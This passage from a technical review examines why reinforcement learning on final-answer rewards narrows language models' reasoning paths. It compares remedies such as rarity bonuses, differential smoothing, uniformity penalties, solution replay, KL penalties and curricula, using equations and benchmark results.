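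*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) avoids judges by setting a minimum success rate. Its measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the answers are right. With τ at 1%, a random guesser on AIME would score zero on nearly every problem, but a model that solves a problem by a valid path 0.4% of the time would also score zero on it. The threshold measures reliability and doesn't distinguish a rare insight from a lucky guess.

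Lean proofs and programming problems have stricter checks, so the drops in coverage on them are better evidence that some of the lost paths were sound. In Zhou and Li's Countdown experiment, the missing solutions were valid by construction. Wen and colleagues' argument therefore applies mainly to benchmarks that check only a short final answer.

### Do common patterns cause the mistakes?

Bu and colleagues reply that Wen and colleagues class rare paths as incorrect and common ones as logically coherent. That isn't quite fair, since Wen and colleagues define a correct chain by its logic and don't mention its frequency. The two groups agree that some rare paths are worthless, and both call for better checks of the reasoning. They disagree about how much of value is left among the other rare paths.

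Bu and colleagues' decimal example shows that an instance can require a rare path, but they constructed it to do so. For evidence from real problems, they cite *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which they say shows that many errors come from misapplying common patterns, such as treating overlapping events as independent. A model that multiplies probabilities by default would need a less common method when the events overlap.

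Sun and colleagues collected 304,865 wrong solutions by 15 models to problems ranging from elementary school to college level. GPT-4o described the mistakes, and a clustering algorithm sorted the descriptions into 39 types. Wrongly assuming independence accounted for 4.3% of GPT-4o's own errors and 0% to 5.9% across the 15 models. Most of the models misunderstood the question more often than that, and such misunderstandings made up 10.3% of GPT-4o's errors. Other types, such as applying the wrong formula, may also include misapplied habits, so the true share of errors caused by such habits could be larger.

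One of their experiments suggests that the right path often wasn't rare. They took 500 cases in which a model had wrongly assumed independence and gave the problems to a model again. It solved 78.9% with an ordinary prompt and 85.0% when the prompt warned about relevant mistakes. The second model may have been stronger than the ones that made the mistakes, but the right path wasn't rare for that model.

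Sun and colleagues also didn't measure how likely the model was to use each method. They kept only wrong solutions, so their data can't show whether successful attempts at the same problems used a less common method. The study shows that models misapply familiar rules, but it doesn't show that they need rare paths to avoid doing so.

### When variety pays

Keeping a rare path has a drawback even when the path is valid. A common way to preserve variety is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over more outputs. For four tasks, Gai and colleagues compared the bonus's effect with the average number of different correct solutions per problem, estimated from 200 problems per task.

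| Task | Correct solutions per problem | Change in pass@8 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0 |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0 |
| Countdown, easier version | 6.5 | +1.0 |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4 |

The bonus helped on tasks with many solutions and hurt on tasks with few. An entropy penalty, which makes outputs less varied, had the reverse effect, helping on MATH-500 and hurting on Countdown.

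A short calculation shows why. Suppose a problem has $m$ correct and $n$ wrong outputs, and the bonus has weight $\tau$. The policy that maximises reward plus bonus gives every correct output the same probability, and its share of right answers is

$$\frac{m\,e^{1/\tau}}{m\,e^{1/\tau} + n}$$

With 10,000 wrong outputs and $\tau$ at 0.1, the model is correct 69% of the time if there is one correct output and 97% of the time if there are 15. The bonus also spreads probability over wrong outputs, but this lowers accuracy less when more correct outputs share the probability.

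Gai and colleagues' result is therefore mostly about the drawbacks of this particular tool. It covers only four tasks, which differ in more than their number of solutions. Having many solutions also doesn't make any one of them more valuable. A model that forgets ten of a Countdown puzzle's 15 solutions can still solve the puzzle, but it can't solve a problem if it forgets the single rare solution.

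Lochab and colleagues consider what happens if some correct answers stop working, for instance because the problems change after training. They look for the policy that keeps the most probability on working answers in the worst case:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{|S| \le s} \; \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}^+ \setminus S} \pi(y \mid x)$$

where $S$ is the set of answers that fail and $s$ is the largest number that can. They prove that an even split over all correct answers is the best choice. In the worst case, the $s$ most probable answers fail. If there are $m$ correct answers, the top $s$ always hold at least $s/m$ of the probability, and they hold exactly that much only if the split is even. With two paths at a ratio of 10 to 1, the model keeps 9% of its probability if the common path fails. With an even split, it keeps 50% whichever fails.

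The guarantee covers only the worst case. If each path is equally likely to fail, every split keeps the same single-attempt accuracy on average. Variety still helps when the model gets several attempts. If a coin flip decides which of two paths stops working, a model that uses only one path has an average pass@8 of 50%, while a model that splits evenly has 99.6%.

Paths usually aren't equally useful, however. Suppose the easy path solves 80% of problems and a rare one solves the other 20%, and the model can't tell which kind it faces. Always taking the easy path solves 80% of problems, no matter how many attempts the model makes. Taking the rare path 10% of the time lowers pass@1 to 74% but raises pass@8 to 91%. The user benefits only if they can recognise the right answer among the eight. Unit tests or a proof checker can do this, but a majority vote would usually pick the easy path's answer.

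### Shortcuts that fail on changed problems

Keeping alternatives would matter more if training on final answers taught models shortcuts that break when a problem changes. The octagon solution shows how this could happen, since an answer check would reward it even though its errors would probably no longer cancel on a polygon with a different number of corners.

Reasoning models show this kind of fragility. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) reviews studies in which irrelevant phrases or altered symbols lowered accuracy considerably. In other studies it reviews, final answers often stayed the same after researchers falsified or removed intermediate steps, which suggests the answers didn't depend on those steps.

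This work doesn't show that answer-only rewards cause shortcuts. Pretraining and SFT can also produce them, and the small arithmetic models in Wang, Alazali and Zhong's experiments learned to ignore their written steps without any reward. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers would need to test the same model before and after RLVR on original and altered problems. If the reward causes shortcuts, the performance gap between the two sets should widen during training, and widen less when the reward also checks the steps.

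### How many problems need a rare path?

None of these studies measures how often real problems need a path that is rare under the base model. Bu and colleagues treat a low success rate as a sign of a rare path, but a low rate can also come from ordinary mistakes along a common path.

For a proper count, researchers would take a sample of problems and list the valid methods for each. They would then estimate how often the base model begins each method, and check whether its common methods would solve the problem if it made no mistakes. For Countdown, a program can list every solution, but for most mathematics problems, experts would have to compile the list, and it might never be complete.

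Whether variety is worthwhile depends on how many problems need the rare path. In the example with two paths, 20% of problems needed the rare one, and taking it 10% of the time lowered the success rate on the first attempt by 6 points but raised the success rate within eight attempts by 11. If only 1% of problems needed it, taking it just as often would lower the first rate by 9.8 points and raise the second by 0.6.

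## What changes to training show about the cause

Researchers have proposed many ways to preserve rare reasoning paths during training. These methods also test the explanations of shortcut reasoning, because the explanations predict that different methods will help.

If training favours the easy path because it is right more often, keeping a rare path should reduce first-attempt accuracy somewhat. If the update rule favours common paths among equally rewarded ones, increasing the probability of every correct path by the same factor should preserve variety with little loss of accuracy. If pretraining limits what a model can learn, reweighting sampled answers shouldn't help with problems that need features the model lacks. If the damage comes from overtraining, fewer updates on solved problems should prevent it. Few researchers stated such predictions in advance, so most of these are inferences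 from the mathematics. A remedy can also work without revealing the cause, since a large enough bonus for rare paths would offset almost any bias against them.

### Training less on solved problems

The simplest remedy is to drop problems that the model solves in every sample. The idea comes from DAPO's dynamic sampling, which also drops problems that the model never solves. In the mathematical model of *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, rejecting easy problems helps to preserve hard paths.

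However, DAPO's version hardly tests this, because these problems give GRPO no training signal anyway, apart from the KL penalty. Dropping them makes training more efficient but doesn't change the balance between paths on the remaining problems. He et al. used a similar filter in all their Lean runs, including the plain GRPO run that showed rank bias. The filter also keeps problems that the model solves in seven of eight samples.

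Reducing the weight of nearly solved problems is a better test. Lochab and colleagues compared one such method, F-GRPO, with GRPO on three models trained on about 10,000 competition problems. Across five mathematics benchmarks, F-GRPO's average pass@64 was 1.5 to 3.2 points higher, and its average pass@1 was 0.7 to 2.7 points lower. This fits the overtraining account. It also fits the view that the easy path wins by being right more often, because that path gains its advantage on easy problems, and the update-rule account, because smaller updates on a problem narrow the range of solutions less.

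Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, tried shifting the weight in both directions. If a share $p$ of the $G$ answers in a group is correct, the absolute values of GRPO's advantages add up to

$$\sum_i |A_i| = 2G\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

GRPO gives the most weight to problems that the model solves half the time, and equal weight to those it solves 25% and 75% of the time. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the advantages divided by $\sqrt{p}$, which favours hard problems, or by $\sqrt{1-p}$, which favours easy ones, where $p$ is the model's success rate on a problem. Favouring hard problems worked best on AIME 2025, while favouring easy ones gave a slightly better pass@1 on AMC23 and MATH. The model learned fastest when training emphasised easy problems early and hard problems later, which a simple rule against training on solved problems would not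 predict.

MaxRL, another variant of policy-gradient training, shifts weight between problems more strongly. If $R$ of $G$ answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of

$$\frac{G}{R} - 1$$

Under MaxRL, if only one of 16 sampled answers is correct, it gets an advantage of 15. If eight are correct, each gets 1. Under Dr.GRPO, which omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, these advantages are 0.94 and 0.5. d'Aliberti and colleagues compared the two methods on standard mathematics benchmarks. On AMC23, pass@32 was 87.5% before training, 76.7% after Dr.GRPO and 85.0% after MaxRL. On MATH-500, it was 89.4%, 88.9% and 90.2%, respectively. The MaxRL results come from a single run, and AMC23 has only 40 problems.

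MaxRL still treats all correct answers to the same problem alike. On ModeBench, where the checker distinguishes kinds of solution, MaxRL reduced variety in at least four of the five types of task. Changing how much weight each problem gets may therefore protect coverage without protecting the alternative solutions to each problem. If so, lost coverage and lost variety are partly separate effects and may have different explanations.

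### A bonus for unlikely proofs

Other remedies change how training treats the correct answers to a single problem. He and colleagues gave unlikely proofs a larger reward than likely ones:

$$r_i = R_i\left(1 - \beta_{\text{rank}}\,\frac{G - \mathrm{rank}_i}{G}\right)$$

Here $R_i$ is 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise, and the rank rises from 0 for the most probable attempt in the group. They used groups of 32 attempts and set $\beta_{\text{rank}}$ to 0.25. A valid proof gets a reward of 0.75 if it is the most probable attempt and 0.99 if it is the least probable.

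The bonus matters most on theorems that the model nearly always proves. If 8 of 32 attempts succeed, the average reward is about 0.22, so the most probable valid proof scores 0.53 above average and the least probable scores 0.77 above. If 31 succeed, the average is about 0.84, so the most probable valid proof scores below average and training makes it less likely. Correctness therefore doesn't determine the direction of each update in such groups, although He and colleagues write that it still does.

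During one pass over the 9,600 training theorems, the model with the bonus proved 8,023, compared with 7,860 under plain GRPO. On held-out theorems, coverage improved substantially at large numbers of attempts but fell slightly at one and two. The runs with the bonus also used a stronger KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.10 instead of 0.02). In a control run with only the stronger penalty, coverage stopped deteriorating but did not rise much above the original model's, and the rarest proofs still did not become more likely. The penalty alone therefore can't explain the improvement.

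### More updates from the same samples

He and colleagues also trained two or three times on each batch of samples instead of once, without any bonus, and this change gives a better clue to the cause. The extra steps activate GRPO's limit on how far a probability can move.

Suppose the limit lets a path's probability grow by at most 20%, and the model has an easy correct path at 40% and a rare one at 4%. The first steps raise the easy path to 48%, where the limit stops it. Further steps can still raise the rare path, up to 4.8%. If it gets there, both paths have grown by the same factor, so their ratio is still 10 to 1, as it would be under mirror ascent. The match is only rough for a language model, because GRPO usually applies the limit to each token.

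With two updates per batch, the model proved 8,008 training theorems, almost as many as with the bonus. Training still favoured common proofs, but it raised the probability of rare ones often enough to improve coverage. The control run with the stronger KL penalty differed only in the number of updates, so both runs had the same reward and pretrained features. If overtraining or the greater accuracy of common paths had caused the loss of coverage, extra updates should have made it appear sooner.

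A second update lengthened each training step from about 190 to 260 seconds, and training became unstable with four updates.

### Differential smoothing

Gai and colleagues avoid the main drawback of an entropy bonus, its spread of probability to wrong answers, by rewarding rarity only among correct ones. Their method, differential smoothing, changes GRPO's advantages to

$$A_i^{\text{DS}} = A_i + \begin{cases} -\gamma_p \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x) & \text{if } y_i \text{ is correct} \\ +\gamma_n \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x) & \text{if } y_i \text{ is wrong} \end{cases}$$

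where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that produced the samples. Because the logarithm of a probability is negative, an unlikely answer gains if it is correct and loses if it is wrong.

The effect on the balance between paths is easiest to see in the version of the theory with a KL penalty. If the bonus uses the base model's probabilities, two correct paths with a base ratio of $\rho$ end up with a ratio of

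$$\rho^{\,1-\gamma_p/\beta}$$

With $\gamma_p$ at half of $\beta$, a ratio of 10 to 1 shrinks to about 3.2 to 1. With $\gamma_p$ equal to $\beta$, the paths become equally likely. Gai and colleagues also prove that, for any entropy bonus, some setting of their method does at least as well on both accuracy and variety without moving further from the base model. (The inequality they print for variety points the wrong way, probably through a misprint.)

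The tests of differential smoothing used Countdown with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and mathematics with models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On the mathematics benchmarks, its pass@1 was 0.2 to 2.9 points higher than GRPO's, and its pass@64 was 0.5 to 6.7 points higher. In a comparison of up to 8,192 attempts, GRPO ended 3.8 points below the base model, and differential smoothing ended 1.6 points above it. Differential smoothing also beat He and colleagues' bonus at every number of attempts on both MATH-500 and Countdown. Using only one half of its formula gave worse results than using both.

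It is less clear that the method rewards hard paths. On Countdown, Gai and colleagues set $\gamma_p$ to 0.03, so a step with a probability of 1% adds 0.14 to the advantage of a correct answer. If the formula sums over whole texts, as written, a hundred ordinary tokens with a probability of 90% each together add 0.32. A long answer made of ordinary tokens can therefore earn a larger bonus than a shorter one with an unlikely step.

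### A penalty for uneven solutions

Lochab and colleagues start from the even split that their theory recommends. For each problem, they maximise

$$\log Z - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u\,\|\,q)$$

where $Z$ is the total probability of correct answers, $q$ is the model's split among them and $u$ is an even split. In practice, GRPO's total push towards the $n$ correct samples stays the same, and each sample gets a share of

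$$w_i = \frac{1-\tau}{n} + \tau\,\frac{1/\hat q_i}{\sum_j 1/\hat q_j}$$

where $\hat q_i$ is the sample's probability relative to the other correct samples. Suppose a group contains ten copies of an easy path and one copy of a path a tenth as likely. GRPO gives the rare path 9% of the total push. With $\tau$ at 0.2, its share rises to 17%.

The results, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, show a clear gain in coverage.

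| Model | Pass@1, GRPO (%) | Pass@1, with penalty (%) | Pass@64, GRPO (%) | Pass@64, with penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.75 | 39.71 | 74.81 | 78.27 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.38 | 47.62 | 79.69 | 83.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.05 | 33.94 | 68.37 | 73.19 |

Lochab and colleagues highlight a 10-point gain in pass@64 on AIME 2024, from 70% to 80%, for the distilled 7-billion-parameter model. Their table shows a larger gain, 13.3 points, for Qwen2.5-7B. The contest has 30 problems, so these gains amount to three and four problems. Correct solutions also had fewer equations in common, with the average share of distinct equations rising from 18.2% to 21.5%.

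A less targeted method, which adds a bonus for uncertain tokens to the advantage, did almost as well on coverage. On the two 7-billion-parameter models, its average pass@64 was within 0.8 points of the uniformity penalty's, but its pass@1 was 1.2 to 1.9 points lower. More variety of any kind may therefore account for much of the gain in coverage, while the focus on correct answers may mainly protect accuracy.

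If the easy path were more accurate, training the model to vary its reasoning should lower pass@1. But differential smoothing raised pass@1, and the uniformity penalty lowered it noticeably on only one of three models. This suggests that the easy path and other correct paths are about equally reliable, but the evidence is weak because the expected drop can be small. In the decimal example, if the model moved 10% of its answers to plain questions from digit comparison to a calculation that fails one time in five, its accuracy on those questions would drop by only 2 points.

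### Smaller rewards for correct answers

Yu and colleagues also tried a cruder change, dividing the advantages of all correct answers by ten and leaving those of wrong answers unchanged. This gave higher pass@k than GRPO on all three benchmarks. At 256 attempts, the resulting model kept up with the base model, whereas the GRPO-trained model fell behind it on AMC23 and MATH. Multiplying the advantages of correct answers by ten instead made the model's outputs much less varied.

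With exact gradients on a single problem, dividing by ten would not change which paths win. If a share $V$ of answers is correct, it multiplies the whole average update by

$$0.1 + 0.9V$$

With smaller steps, the model would follow the same route more slowly. The benefit must therefore come from something outside that calculation, such as chance in sampling, or from the fact that smaller steps amount to less training. Comparing the training runs after equal progress on the training problems would help separate these possibilities.

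The factor is 0.19 when 10% of answers are correct and 0.91 when 90% are, so the change shifts weight from hard problems to nearly solved ones. Coverage still improved, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training on nearly solved problems causes most of the damage. The method sometimes made training unstable, which limits its use as a remedy.

### Replaying stored solutions

All these methods depend on the model still sampling the rare path. d'Aliberti and colleagues removed this condition by storing solutions. For each training problem, their method keeps one example of every kind of correct solution it finds, up to 16, and goes on training on them with the loss

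$$L_{\text{replay}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{B}} \frac{\log \pi_\theta(e_c \mid x)}{|e_c|}$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the store for problem $x$, $e_c$ is the stored solution of kind $c$ and $|e_c|$ is its length in tokens.

Replaying stored solutions is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own discoveries, so the $q-p$ formula for SFT applies. Suppose the store holds one easy and one rare solution, to which the model currently gives probabilities of 40% and 4%. Each makes up half of the replayed data. Ignoring length, replay raises the easy solution's score in proportion to 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.10 and the rare solution's to 0.5 − 0.04 = 0.46. By contrast, ordinary policy gradients push the easy solution ten times as hard as the rare one.

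d'Aliberti and colleagues added replay to Dr.GRPO for three models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Averaged over ModeBench's five types of task, pass@8 was 28 to 44 points higher than without replay. The probability that two correct answers were of different kinds was also higher, by 0.13 to 0.29. On average, replay beat eight other methods on both measures, including Lochab and colleagues' penalty, although d'Aliberti and colleagues did not tune the competing methods for these tasks. Replay needed no extra samples but did use extra computation for training.

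One experiment tested whether equal weighting mattered by comparing replay with a version that weighted each kind of solution by how often the model had found it. With the 0.5-billion-parameter model, equal weights yielded about 0.3 more kinds of solution per problem in eight attempts, but made no detectable difference to pass@8. Remembering solutions seems enough to raise accuracy, but variety also depends on keeping frequent solutions from dominating the training data.

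Replay also helped on ordinary mathematics. Dr.GRPO lowered pass@32 on OlympiadBench from 62.8% to 54.6%, and adding replay brought it back to 62.0%. Checking answers against a key doesn't distinguish one derivation from another, so the replay store held only one solution per problem, and replay can't have worked by balancing several. Replay also added training on problems the model had already solved, which shouldn't raise coverage according to the overtraining account. Such updates may be harmless or even useful if they train the model on an earlier solution instead of reinforcing whichever one it is currently most likely to produce.

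### When staying close to the reference helps

A KL penalty also preserves earlier behaviour, but it applies to everything the reference model does, including its mistakes. d'Aliberti and colleagues compared replay with six strengths of KL penalty on the 0.5-billion-parameter model. Results under the strongest penalty ($\beta = 0.3$) varied greatly between tasks.

| Task and method | Pass@8 (%) | Chance that two correct answers differ in kind |
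|---|---|---|
| Choosing ingredients for a snack, KL penalty | 82.5 | 0.93 |
| Choosing ingredients for a snack, replay | 79.7 | 0.56 |
| Algebra, KL penalty | 20.7 | 0.10 |
| Algebra, replay | 81.6 | 0.04 |

On the snack task, the starting model's correct answers already scored 0.91 for variety. The penalty kept the model close to that mix, and accuracy stayed high. On the algebra task, the same penalty apparently kept the model close to a reference model that rarely succeeded.

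The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty explains how this can happen. The odds of a correct answer can rise by at most a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 28 when $\beta$ is 0.3. If a reference is right 30% of the time, the best policy is right 92% of the time. If the reference is right 0.1% of the time, the best policy reaches only 2.7%, which gives a pass@8 of about 20%. (These starting rates are invented.)

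The penalty can also preserve a lack of variety, since the best policy under it gives correct paths the same relative probabilities as the reference model does. It therefore suits a reference model that already solves the task in many ways, but is a handicap with a narrow or weak one. Replay has a different limit, since it can keep only the solutions that the model finds during training.

These results reveal little about why training without a penalty narrows a model's solutions, because staying close to the reference should preserve the reference's mix of solutions whether training favours easy paths for their accuracy or for their frequency. However, the algebra result suggests that features from pretraining weren't the obstacle in that case, since with replay the same model learned from its own successes to solve most of the problems.

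### Does the order of problems matter?

Curriculum learning presents easy problems before hard ones. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, prove that it can save an exponential number of samples. In their model, a solution requires $k$ choices in a row, each among roughly $d$ options, and the base model picks evenly among the options. If training rewards only the final answer, the right first choice makes a reward noticeably more likely only when all the later choices are right too. The difference is tiny, and detecting a difference of size $g$ takes about $1/g^2$ samples. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the numbers of samples are

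$$\text{without a curriculum: at least } d^{\,2k+2} \qquad\qquad \text{with a curriculum: at most } (k+1)\,d^2$$

The curriculum either lengthens the task one step at a time or starts with most of the solution as a hint and gradually removes it. In a simulation with eight options and three choices, learning took 76 samples with a curriculum and 1,600,076 without one.

The proof assumes a reward at every intermediate stage, which an ordinary answer key doesn't provide. Its base model also gives every option about the same probability, so no easy path can displace the right one. The theorem therefore shows how a curriculum can help a model find a rare path, but not how it could stop training from eliminating one.

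In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) found that the order of training problems made almost no difference to the performance of real language models. They trained models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on arithmetic word problems and knights-and-knaves puzzles, using both SFT and reinforcement learning. They compared random order with two easy-to-hard schedules and two hard-to-easy ones, using the same number of updates in every run. The tests included problems harder than any in training. No schedule consistently beat random order. On arithmetic problems with 11 or more steps, for example, Llama-3.2-1B scored 3% before training, 27% after GRPO in random order and 28% after GRPO in order of difficulty.

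The two results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Bu and colleagues compared a curriculum with training on the full task alone, whereas Mordig and colleagues compared it with a random order, which includes easy problems throughout. Ran-Milo and colleagues' models also did much better when the training mix included easier problems, so including them may matter more than their order. Mordig and colleagues' models could already solve many of the training problems at the start, so rewards were not scarce. They tested only fixed schedules and measured accuracy, so order might still affect variety, and a schedule that adapts to the model might do better.

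Order did matter in a different kind of task. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, asked 207 people to sort eight cartoon insects into good and bad. A single feature gave the right answer for six of them, and the other two were exceptions. All participants saw each insect equally often, but some saw the exceptions mostly late, some mostly early and some in a random order. By the final test, 65% of those who saw them late had learned both the rule and the exceptions, compared with 44% for random order and 19% for those who saw them early. Small neural networks trained on the same sequences showed the same pattern, with 51%, 41% and 29% respectively. Part of the networks' benefit from late exceptions came from having seen them recently, but most of it remained when all the networks ended training with the same block of examples.

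In a second experiment, Rubruck and colleagues first taught the learners either a rule about one feature or a rule combining two. In the networks taught the one-feature rule, internal representations collapsed almost to a single dimension. Seeing the exceptions late then raised these networks' accuracy on the exceptions by 5.1 points, compared with 1.8 points for the other networks. This difference disappeared when the researchers froze the internal layer, although late exceptions still helped both sets of networks by about 11 points. Among 1,027 people, the effect of order depended on earlier learning in a similar way. This supports the idea that early training can shape features in a way that makes later exceptions harder to learn, which is close to Nguyen and colleagues' view of pretraining.

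A longer arithmetic problem needs more of the same steps, whereas an exception in the insect study contradicts the easy rule. Training order may therefore matter mainly when hard problems need a different method from easy ones. The networks in the insect study had only 32 hidden units, learned from labelled examples and produced no chains of thought, so this idea would still need testing on language models.

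### Which explanations the results favour

The table compares the predictions with the outcomes. "Accuracy" means that training favours the easy path because it is right more often, "frequency" means that the update rule favours whichever correct path is more common, and "features" means that pretraining limits what the model can learn.

| Change to training | Accuracy predicts | Frequency predicts | Features predict | Outcome |
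|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less weight on nearly solved problems | Better coverage | Slightly better coverage | Better coverage if hard problems build new features | Better coverage, lower pass@1 |
| Several updates per batch | Faster loss of rare paths | Better coverage, because of the limit on growth | Little change | Better coverage |
| Larger rewards for rare correct answers | More variety, lower pass@1 | More variety at little cost | Gains only on paths the model can sample | More variety, small or no cost in pass@1 |
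| Strong KL penalty | Preserves the original mix | Preserves the original mix | Slow learning on unfamiliar tasks | Depends on the reference |
| Replay with equal weights | More variety | More variety | Gains only on solutions already found | More variety, higher accuracy |
| Easy problems first | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Helps when the hard cases break the easy rule | No gain on language models, a gain on small networks |

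Rarity bonuses, replay and giving less weight to solved problems would help under more than one explanation, so their success is a reason to use them but only weak evidence about the cause. The results from extra updates per batch best distinguish between the explanations, and they support the one based on frequency, but they come from one model and one domain.

Most of these remedies only change how the model learns from its own samples, so limits from pretraining can't explain the losses that the remedies reverse. Such limits could still matter for problems that stay unsolved under every remedy. Most gains over the starting model are modest, such as differential smoothing's 1.6 points at 8,192 attempts.

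The accuracy explanation is harder to rule out, because none of these studies measured how often each path succeeds across the training set. A direct test would use a task with two known paths and vary their accuracy and starting frequency separately. If the paths are equally accurate, only the frequency explanation predicts that the rarer one will shrink. If the rarer path also shrinks when every correct path grows by the same factor, as under mirror ascent, the cause must be a difference in accuracy or interference between problems.
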